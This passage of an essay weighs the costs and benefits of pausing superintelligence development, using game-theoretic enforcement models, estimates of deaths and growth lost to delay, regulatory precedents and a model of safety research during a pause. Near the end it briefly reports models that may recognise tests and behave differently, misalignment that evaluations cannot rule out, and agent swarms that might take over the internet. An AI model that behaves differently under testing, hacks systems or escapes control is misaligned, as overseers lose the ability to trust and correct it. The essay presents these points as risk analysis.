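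Inspectors therefore have less and less time to discover cheating. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race, while a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both race again. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Maintaining that chance requires more intensive monitoring as the catch-up time shrinks, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

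| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | It never holds |

The dates are illustrative, because Gan had no evidence for the values he assumed countries place on each outcome. The shrinking catch-up time is a more reliable result, and it is a serious problem for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's five-year pause. An agreement that also stopped countries from adding chips would keep chip growth from shortening the catch-up time, although secret work on algorithms could still shorten it.

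Gan's argument also assumes that even a temporary lead over a paused rival is valuable. In the example, a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would pull ahead for a while, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. If only the final result mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

The threat to restart must also be believable. Extreme danger makes an agreement more valuable but, at least initially, harder to enforce. If a race carries the 80% risk in Gan's scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, and the follower can exploit this. After about six months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat believable, but by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive.

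### Rivals who do not believe in the danger

In all these models, the players have the same estimate of the danger, or at least estimates that mirror each other. Real governments and companies disagree about the danger, and Carlsmith accepts that this can make the situation worse than either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Someone who thinks misalignment is a fantasy may rush no matter what others do, and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down.

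Suppose one such country in Carlsmith's example puts the chance of extinction at 2%, whoever builds superintelligence and however fast. It then values a race between equals as much as a mutual pause, at 0.98 × (1 + *v*)/2, so even a slight loss from delay makes it prefer the race. Its cautious rival, still using Carlsmith's original numbers, then does best by racing too, so one sceptical country is enough to start a race that the other considers disastrous.

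Hatred of a rival can have the same effect. A country that accepts all of Carlsmith's probabilities will prefer a race to a mutual pause if *v* is below −0.8, meaning it considers life under its rival far worse than extinction.

A country that doubts the risk of misalignment may still have reasons to slow down. If it expected only a 30% chance of winning a race, it would prefer a mutual pause that left neither side dominant. Carlsmith notes that governments unconvinced by the case for misalignment might join an agreement to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. This gives a follower a reason to cooperate but not a leader, so the leader's scepticism is the harder problem. Rewards, threats or convincing evidence of the danger could change the leader's decision.

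Few company leaders deny the risk outright. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put it at 10% or more, and that Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, say it is not zero. But people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether a particular system is safe enough to launch. If five developers each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging the same dangerous system to be safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would launch it.

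## What delay costs in health and economic growth

Worldwide, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Delaying superintelligence by a year would be responsible for all 62 million deaths only if superintelligence would prevent every one, nothing else would prevent any of them, and the launch were certain to succeed. Opponents of delay often cite the full figures as the harm done by waiting.

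### How many deaths a delay would cause

Suppose instead that superintelligence would eventually prevent half of all deaths, that medicine would prevent a third of those deaths without it, and that a launch has a 90% chance of going well. Under these assumptions, which are guesses, a one-year delay would result in about 19 million more deaths, or more than 50,000 a day. That is less than a third of the full count.

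New treatments might take years to reach patients after superintelligence is launched, but that lag does not in itself make a delay less harmful. If the treatments took twenty years, launching a year later would bring them a year later, and people who died in the twenty-first year after the original launch date would miss them. The delay would do less harm if the world used it to prepare, for example by building hospitals and drug factories that the treatments would otherwise have to wait for.

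Extinction would kill all eight billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths. A one-year delay that leads to 19 million deaths is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about a quarter of a point. If the delay led to the full 62 million deaths, it would have to lower the risk by 0.8 points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 2.3 points using the lower death count, or 7.8 using the higher one. By either count, Barnett can consistently refuse to wait ten years for a one-point reduction and agree to wait one year for a ten-point reduction.

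Counting deaths gives a 90-year-old's death the same weight as a child's. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, whereas extinction would also kill all the young. Counting years of life lost instead therefore strengthens the case for delay, unless the new treatments would have given old people many more decades too.

### How soon cures could arrive

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In the same essay, he calls for slower progress in frontier AI, so he must either accept some extra deaths for the sake of safety or expect the slowdown to delay cures very little.

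AI is already good at some laboratory work. IFP, an American policy institute, cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes and did much better than human virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. Such skills could speed up the search for treatments, as well as for weapons. But a new treatment must also pass tests in people, and *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) notes that clinical trials often need several thousand participants and take years.

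If a drug halves a 1% yearly risk of death, a standard formula shows that a trial must run until about 65 participants have died to meet the usual statistical requirements. That takes more than four years with 2,000 participants, half of them taking the drug, and about five months with 20,000. A superintelligence could shorten trials by organising much larger ones or by finding drugs with stronger effects. However, researchers cannot learn from a five-month trial whether a drug causes cancer ten years later. Computer models of the body might eventually replace some trials, but researchers would first have to check the models' predictions against real patients.

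Building factories and expanding health services takes time too. By the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. Vitamin A deficiency kills about 71,600 children a year in India, according to figures used in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014), although supplements that prevent it have existed for many years. Existing medicine could already prevent some of the 62 million yearly deaths, so a new discovery would not necessarily help with those.

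Amodei's forecast may be right about how soon AI could find cures, but most patients would benefit later than that. A superintelligence might also speed up manufacturing and distribution, but nobody has evidence of how much.

### What faster growth is worth

Delay could also deprive the world of years of rapid economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023; journal version 2024) asks how much extinction risk such growth would justify. He infers the value of life from what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death. By this measure, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000.

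Suppose that every year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. Losing 1% of a year of life is as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption, so the 10% gain is worth the risk. If the chance of extinction is 2%, the loss is equivalent to 12% of a year's consumption, which is more than the gain, so people should not use AI at all.

As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people value safety more as they get richer, so even at a 1% annual risk they should eventually stop. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as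 much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

Jones also considers a one-off risk at launch, as most models of superintelligence do. In this version of his model, society either launches AI now or never does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking if AI raises growth to 10%, halves the death rate, or does both. Jones reports the figures for growth alone and for both together, and the others follow from his formula.

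| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Halved death rate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of all the well-being that consumption could provide. Even immediate, unlimited wealth would therefore justify a risk of only about 7%.

Longer lives are worth much more than extra consumption because additional years don't lose value as additional consumption does. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and a good year at age 150 is worth as much as one at 50. Extinction also takes away years of life, so people are weighing a chance of losing years against a chance of gaining them. For anyone whose risk aversion is 2 or more, better medicine accounts for nearly all the risk worth taking, and faster growth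 adds only a few percentage points to that risk.

Growth matters more to poor people. When risk aversion is 2, Jones's formula implies that someone who consumes $10,000 a year should accept a 21% risk for faster growth alone, compared with 4.9% for someone who consumes $40,000. This assumes that the poorer person's consumption would grow as fast as everyone else's.

### The cost of waiting in Jones's model

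Jones compares launching now with never launching, but his formulas can also be used to calculate the loss from a delay. Suppose risk aversion is 2 and AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 10%. In twenty years, people would be 7.4 times as rich as they are today with an immediate launch, and 3.3 times as rich with a ten-year delay. Yet the delay would lower total well-being, as Jones measures it, by only 1.6%, because people who are already rich gain little from becoming richer. If AI would also halve the death rate, the delay would lower total well-being by 5.8%.

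In that second case, with a 10% risk from launching today, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk to below about 9.5%, and waiting ten years would be worthwhile if it cut the risk to below about 5%. Safety research that removed only a fiftieth of the remaining risk each year would not justify either wait, but research that removed a tenth each year would justify both, because it would lower the risk to 9% after one year and 3.5% after ten.

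Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk has fallen. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post, adds pauses to his model. After a programming error was fixed in 2025, the extended model showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

Giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. Suppose risk aversion is 2 and AI would bring unlimited consumption. If AI would not lengthen life, reducing the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI would halve the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. The 91% figure applies only if refusing to launch now means giving up those longer lives forever. If people can wait for a safer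 system, they have no reason to accept such a risk, so the figure is consistent with Bostrom's argument that safety matters far more than speed.

Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and they should accept less risk than his figures suggest.

Spending money on safety could lower the risk without any delay. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger lies within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of national output on safety every year. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic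 in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. It is uncertain whether researchers could use so much money well, and some safety work may take time regardless of funding.

### Why another estimate is so much lower

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) conclude that almost no extinction risk is worth taking unless risk aversion is low. In their model, AI takes over economic decisions and growth rises from 1.75% a year to as much as 40%. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, the acceptable risk is 45% when risk aversion is 1, but 0.28% when it is 1.5, a level they consider realistic. (Their text says 0.0028%, but their table gives 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) When risk aversion is 2, the acceptable risk is about one in 90,000.

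These tiny figures result mainly from an implausibly high value of life. Growiec and Prettner assume that life at subsistence level has no value, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. That would mean someone who spends $47,000 a year could subsist on $1 a year. At that ratio, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption when risk aversion is 1.5 and 47,000 years when it is 2. Jones's figure, based on how people actually behave, is six years.

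The next table keeps their growth and discount rates but values a year of life at six years of consumption.

| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk according to Growiec and Prettner | Acceptable risk with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The acceptable risk still falls steeply as risk aversion rises, so risk aversion matters most in both papers. But an acceptable risk of 8% or 16% is substantial, and neither figure includes any benefit to health. The model therefore gives no good reason to reject a risk of, say, 1%, although it would still be worth paying a great deal to remove that risk.

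Growiec and Prettner add that the people who decide whether to launch, such as political leaders and heads of AI companies, may be much less averse to risk than the public. Someone with a risk aversion of 1 would want to take gambles that most of the people affected would refuse.

They also consider an AI that works well at first but later causes extinction. With 30% growth, 3% discounting and a risk aversion of 1, using such a system would be worthwhile even if extinction were certain, as long as it came at least 42 years later. Few parents would agree to this. At a 3% discount rate, well-being a century from now counts for only a twentieth as much as it does today, so these calculations give little weight to the grandchildren of people alive now.

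### What caution has cost elsewhere

Nobody can yet measure the losses from delaying superintelligence, but researchers have estimated the losses from caution with other technologies. Drug regulators can mistakenly approve a drug that does not work or reject one that does. Trials usually limit the chance of the first mistake to 2.5% and allow about a 20% chance of the second, whether the disease is mild or deadly. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace these numbers to other industries, especially manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm.

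In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used US data on the burden of disease to estimate the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one, then calculated which threshold would do the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it at an advanced stage, the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer, the best limit is between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual limit is too lax. The earlier working paper gives 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

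The method counts the harm from ineffective treatment both during and after a trial. The main result supports Bostrom's point that people who will soon die anyway should accept more risk. But a failed launch of superintelligence would also kill healthy people and nobody could reverse it, whereas a dying patient who takes a useless drug endangers nobody else, and a regulator can withdraw the drug later.

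Golden Rice is a genetically engineered crop that supplies vitamin A. Scientists developed a prototype in 1999, and breeders expected to have varieties ready for farmers by 2002, but ten years later India had still not approved it. India loses about 2.3 million years of healthy life to vitamin A deficiency each year. Using a pessimistic forecast of the crop's effects, Wesseler and Zilberman calculated that the ten-year delay led to the loss of two million years of healthy life, or 1.4 million after discounting at 3% a year. In their model, the delay made sense only if the Indian government believed the rice had other disadvantages worth at least $1.7 billion, about 85 times the cost of introducing it.

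Critics objected that Golden Rice was not ready in 2002. In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied that they had relied on experienced breeders' expectations, and that regulation had slowed development by making it very expensive to test several versions at once. Still, breeders can be too optimistic. If the rice would not have been ready until 2007 even under lighter rules, regulation caused only half of the ten-year delay.

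The calculation also shows why it is misleading to count the whole burden of a disease as harm caused by delaying a remedy. On the pessimistic forecast, a crop designed specifically to prevent vitamin A deficiency would have removed only about 9% of the harm in an average year. Superintelligence, likewise, might prevent far fewer than the 62 million deaths that occur each year.

Japan's response to the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shows how caution can kill indirectly. The country shut down its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated how many more people died in cold weather because the higher prices led them to use less heating. If their estimates hold for the whole country, the price increases probably killed more people within four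 years than the accident did. Their figure for the accident includes 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The evacuation was also a precaution, although radiation might have killed more people without it.

Japan gave up a technology that people already depended on. The closest equivalent in AI would be switching off existing models, which few advocates of delay propose. People can still lose by waiting for a technology they have never had, as the children who might have eaten Golden Rice did, but they don't have to cope with its sudden removal.

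Caution can also save lives, as it did with thalidomide. The German company Grünenthal sold this sedative as safe, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, the drug was available in 46 countries before a ban in November 1961. Thalidomide caused malformations in at least 10,000 children, about half of them in West Germany, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*.

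In September 1960, an American company applied for approval to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration, refused because the drug had not been adequately tested (NIH, *Frances Kathleen Oldham Kelsey, MD*). WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts 17 American cases, against more than 2,500 in Germany. At the West German rate, the United States would have had roughly 8,000 cases based on WETA's German figure, or 16,000 based on a higher German estimate.

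Kelsey's caution did patients little harm, since they could take other sedatives. She also needed to wait only 14 months, because other countries were already using the drug and the evidence of harm came from them. A government that delays superintelligence may not be able to learn from another country's mistake, because a failed launch anywhere could kill people everywhere.

### What a slowdown would leave alone

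A limit on frontier development need not stop people from using existing models. Doctors could keep adopting them, and researchers could keep building medical tools with them. People would therefore lose only the additional benefit that stronger models would have brought during the slowdown.

IFP suggests pacing only the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research, and only once they pass a set threshold. Companies would then move computing power and staff to safety work, to serving more users, or to specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, and some people could benefit sooner than if companies devoted everything to building the next model.

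The choice of policy can therefore matter as much as the length of the delay. IFP warns that a proposed ban on AI data centres would slow frontier research but also deprive hospitals and scientists of computing power. A treaty that stopped the production of new chips would have a similar effect, though it would also reduce the overhang. Measures that make a pause easier to enforce can also make it more harmful to health and economic growth.

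Existing models cannot replace stronger ones indefinitely. During a one-year pause, many hospitals and companies would still be learning to use the systems they had, so they might lose little. After ten years, they would have adopted most of what was useful, and the remaining diseases would be those that existing models could not help cure. Each further year of delay would then do more harm than the first, unless specialised medical AI continued to improve while general systems did not.

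## Whether extra time produces safer AI

Every calculation of the best launch date requires a rate of safety progress, which people have so far had to guess. If the rate is zero, waiting is pointless, but a rate of 10% a year can justify waiting for decades. The real rate depends on what researchers could do with the extra time.

Amodei thinks safety researchers could have done little with extra time in 2023, when models could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models sometimes cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can test explanations and remedies on them.

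Amodei's company was building frontier models in 2023, so he has an interest in believing that a pause then would have been useless. A pause might still have given governments time to set up inspections of chips and data centres, which don't depend on the models' capabilities. But his point about experiments is sound, because researchers can hardly test a remedy for behaviour that no model yet shows.

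A month of safety research may be worth more near the end of development than at the beginning, because researchers would be studying systems much like the ones they fear and would have capable AI to help them. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" after AGI arrives for the same reason. If so, there is a reason to save political support for a delay until late in development. But the most informative systems may also be the hardest to control, and developers might not recognise the right moment to pause until it had passed.

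### What a year of safety research could achieve

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan imagines a company going from an AI that can do all software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The company spends 50% of its compute on building stronger models, 45% on serving customers and 5% on safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months.

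The danger at any moment, as a monthly rate, is:

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*v*] × e^(−*S*)

*F* is the capability of the best model, and *v* is how fast it rises. Running the model for a month carries a danger of *h*, and advancing to a stronger one carries a danger of *k* per unit of capability. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, measured so that each increase of 0.69 halves the danger of all later models.

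Suppose a regulator caps λ, the combined danger from the three leading companies, at 0.0492 a month, which is just under a 5% monthly chance of catastrophe. If researchers had no safety knowledge, merely running the final model would carry a danger of 2.82 a month, 57 times the cap, and catastrophe would be 94% likely within a month. To bring the final model under the cap, researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times.

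When the company uses its usual 5% of compute for safety research, it removes 8.3% of the remaining danger each month, so the danger halves about every eight months. If it uses all its compute for safety research, it has twenty times as much but learns only 2.7 times as fast, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. The danger then halves every 2.9 months, and 5.8 halvings take about 17 months, during which the company does nothing else.

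The regulator also wants the company to fall no more than a year behind its original schedule, since a rival might overtake it. That leaves 30 months for both safety research and development. Gan's solution is for the company to stop development for a year, put all its compute into safety research, and then follow its original schedule exactly one year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research that would have needed half its compute a year earlier needs only an eighth, and the other seven-eighths can go to safety.

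If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, this plan leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe. As long as research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, the plan stays within the cap and the risk is at most 8%. Development at full speed carries a 75% risk at the assumed productivity, and more if research is less productive.

Customers would receive nothing for 30 months but would lose only 13% of the services they could have had over five years. Compute and model quality grow so fast in the scenario that only about 7% of the five-year total comes in the first two years. A company probably couldn't survive 30 months without customers unless a government paid its bills. A version of the plan with only seven and a half months of full-time safety research would give up 4.1% of five-year services, but it would leave an 8% risk even if research is as productive as Gan assumes.

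### How much depends on guesses

Gan's calculation cannot show that extra time helps, because it assumes that it does. The AI Futures Project judged that a government cap on risk, backed by outside safety assessments, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this as a year-long pause and works backwards from the 40% to get the 8.3% a month rate of safety progress. That is 64% a year, far faster than the 10% a year that justified a 29-year wait in the example of Binder's formula.

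The 75% is also a judgment, and a high one. Gan mentions a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10% for comparable outcomes. A lower starting risk would also lower the remaining risk, but the amount of safety research required would stay the same if the regulator tightened the cap in proportion. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, the company could spend longer learning during development, but customers would lose 43% of five years' services under the full plan.

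The model is more useful for working out how productive safety research must be for a pause to help. At the start of Gan's scenario, running the current AI system carries a danger of 0.00235 a month, and the danger still ahead adds up to 1.386, which corresponds to the 75% risk. An extra month is worthwhile if research in that month removes more than 0.00235/1.386, or 0.17%, of the danger ahead, which is about a fiftieth of the rate Gan assumes. An early pause can therefore help even if safety researchers achieve very little.

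If the extra time doesn't make the models safer, a steady slowdown makes catastrophe more likely, because the company spends more months running each dangerous model. In one of Gan's examples, the company cuts capability research to 7.7% of its compute and finishes in 30 months instead of 18, which raises the risk from 75% to about 80%. In another, a rule limits the company to using models 21 months old in its research. Most of the extra months then come late, when the models are most dangerous, and the risk rises to about 92%.

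Gan also compared two ways of using a year's delay under different assumptions about safety research. In one, the company pauses for a year at the best moment and moves its compute from capability research to safety research. In the other, it develops at full speed until it reaches a monthly cap on danger, then slows just enough to stay under the cap, which the regulator sets so that the total delay is exactly a year. The table shows the risk that remains in each case. At full speed, the risk is 75%.

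| Safety research | Risk with a pause | Risk with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| As productive as Gan assumes | 20% | 65% |
| 50% more productive | 10% | 15% |
| Half as productive | 40% | 96% |
| A quarter as productive | 54% | over 99% |
| Half of what researchers learn stops applying by the end | 33% | 77% |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capabilities | 26% | 99% |
| Productivity rises with the amount of compute | 7% | 1% |

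A company that slows down only when it reaches the cap on monthly risk spends its extra months running its most dangerous models. This works well if researchers can lower the danger quickly, but otherwise the risk accumulates over the months spent just below the cap. A cap of 0.0492 a month permits a total risk of 77% over 30 months. The pause lowers the risk in every row because the company does more of its safety research before the most dangerous stage.

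The row on safety compute reflects a common complaint about alignment research, that methods for making a model follow instructions also make it more useful. In Gan's example, this spillover only slightly reduces the benefit of a pause, but it makes the cap much less effective because the company keeps advancing while it is supposed to be catching up on safety.

### Pausing early or late

In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the start. A year's pause then, with extra safety research, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%, provided the company afterwards returns to its original pace. Additional months of pausing become less valuable as models grow stronger. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause does harm after about month 16, because running the current model for another month adds more danger than researchers can remove from the future.

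A company that planned to pause late would also have to time the pause precisely. In the scenario, it reaches the halfway point in capability only in month 15, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the three months after that. If the company recognised the danger a few weeks late, it could lose most of the time in which a pause would help.

These results assume that researchers learn as much from weak models as from strong ones, and that everything they learn still applies to the final model. Amodei would reject both assumptions for the models of 2023. Gan therefore tries others. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the scenario, an immediate pause is still best. If half of what researchers learn stops applying by the end, the best pause starts in month two, but it hardly improves on an immediate one. Delaying the pause clearly helps only when Gan combines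 the two changes. The best pause then starts in month nine and leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

So even assumptions that favour a late pause give it an advantage of only three percentage points. Amodei's claim about 2023 could still be right, because Gan's scenario begins with an AI that can replace software engineers. If almost nothing researchers learned from 2023 models applied to such a system, a pause that year would have achieved as little as he says.

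Gan's results are harder to reconcile with Bostrom's advice to pause once AGI is ready. In Bostrom's model, researchers make their fastest progress with the finished system, and keeping it in the laboratory adds no danger beyond the ordinary risks of waiting. In Gan's main scenario, the danger ends once the company reaches the final model without losing control, but every model before it is dangerous for as long as the company runs it. AGI would probably arrive before that final model, so pausing to study it would add danger. The better choice depends on whether developers can contain such a system while they study it. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked other companies' computers could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If he is right, the period in which models are both useful to study and easy to contain may be short.

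### What accumulates during a pause

A pause that lets chip production continue delays the final system by less than the length of the pause. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, and compute quadruples in a year, so the possible speed doubles. A company that pauses for a year at the start resumes at twice its original speed and finishes the research in 11.2 months instead of 18. The year-long pause delays the final system by only 5.2 months.

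For a pause of *d* months at the start, the formula is:

delay = (1/*γ*) × ln[1 + (e^(*γd*) − 1) × e^(−18*γ*)]

The growth rate of research speed, *γ*, is about 0.058 a month. The same formula gives the results of longer pauses.

| Length of pause | Delay of the final model | Time from restart to final model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18 months |
| 1 year | 5.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 2 years | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
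| 5 years | 43 months | 1 month |

The last row requires compute to grow a thousandfold over five years, which may be impossible. But the trend explains why many people worry about overhang. The longer chips accumulate, the less time anyone has to react once development resumes. If the companies also stopped adding chips, a one-year pause would delay the final model by a full year.

Faster development after a pause is not necessarily more dangerous. In Gan's model, each step to a stronger system carries the same danger at any speed, so a company that moves faster spends less time running dangerous models along the way. A year's pause at the start therefore lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing, because the extra year with a weak model adds less danger than the company avoids by moving through the strong ones faster. If the pause starts after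 about month 13, when the current model is already too dangerous, it raises the risk unless researchers learn something from it.

This result would reverse if speed made each step sufficiently more dangerous, for example because developers had less time to test one model before training the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model allows for this, and Gan accepts that an overhang could then increase the risk. Software engineers' experience suggests that hurried testing misses faults, so assuming that speed does not matter probably understates the risk of a rapid restart.

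Overhang also leaves less time for safety research after the pause. A year's pause leaves a risk of 15% if the company then returns to its original pace, and about 20% if it uses its accumulated compute to go as fast as it can. (In the second case, the pause starts six weeks later.) The overhang therefore cancels only a small part of the pause's benefit in Gan's scenario. A rule limiting how fast companies may go after a pause would preserve most of that benefit, but it might be hard to enforce on companies that had just waited a year.

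Algorithms also improve during a pause. If they improve at the rate Carlsmith cites, halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a year of research makes each chip almost three times as useful. If compute also quadrupled during a one-year pause, a training run afterward could achieve as much as one using eleven times the original compute with the old algorithms. The increase would be smaller if the pause also prevented the large experiments that researchers use to find better algorithms.

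New methods can also change the speed of progress. The research group Epoch AI compared models that reason at length before answering with models that do not. On three capability measures combined, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers made several changes in the same few months, including giving models more compute to answer each question, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of new methods. Still, if researchers made a similar discovery during a pause on large training runs, companies could all apply it as soon as the pause ended.

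These trends could also prevent governments from pausing later. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as hardware spreads, algorithms improve and companies release catastrophically dangerous models. Officials might not know when this had happened, so the paper recommends early measures that would make later restraint possible at relatively small cost. This is a strong argument for preparing early, but not necessarily for pausing early, because a government could start tracking chips now and still wait for more informative models before it stopped anyone from using the chips.

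### Why current models seem safe

Outside reviewers have recently examined how much of current models' safety comes from safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models as low. The company had rated it very low six months earlier, and thought the evidence could still support that rating. It argued that its models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment it did not know about was unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably keep the faults it did know about from causing a catastrophe.

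METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

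This supports MIRI's reply to Barnett that the good behaviour of weak models is little evidence of how stronger ones will behave. Barnett may be right that developers have made real progress on ordinary behaviour, but they cannot directly test whether a model would avoid causing a catastrophe until it is capable of causing one.

METR's finding also makes a pause more attractive now than it would be later. In Gan's model, a pause is most valuable when the current system poses little danger and most of the danger lies ahead. If METR is right, this describes the models Anthropic assessed. Pausing at that stage would expose people to little extra risk from misalignment, while researchers could study many kinds of bad behaviour on a small scale.

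Anthropic's own list of limitations gives reasons to doubt that the present safety will last. The company acknowledges that models might recognise tests more often than it believes and behave differently as a result, and that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. A sudden change would be a particular problem for a plan to pause late, since developers would have less warning than in Gan's smooth scenario.

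### Faster progress leaves less time

Capabilities have meanwhile begun to advance faster. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

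METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the speed-up on METR's main benchmark measure at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

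The public and rival governments have to trust METR's interpretation for much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants to slow AI development.

The history of Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research shows how hard it could be to recognise the right time for a pause. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the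 company put the figure only just below two and called a higher one plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

People without access to unreleased models had even less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at the released models could conclude that progress had jumped once and then returned to its earlier pace. He considers that view untenable once the internal models are included. He also says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it investigated.

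METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If a developer misread its own progress in this way, a pause planned for late in development and triggered by such a threshold would start too late or not at all.

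### Whether safety research is keeping up

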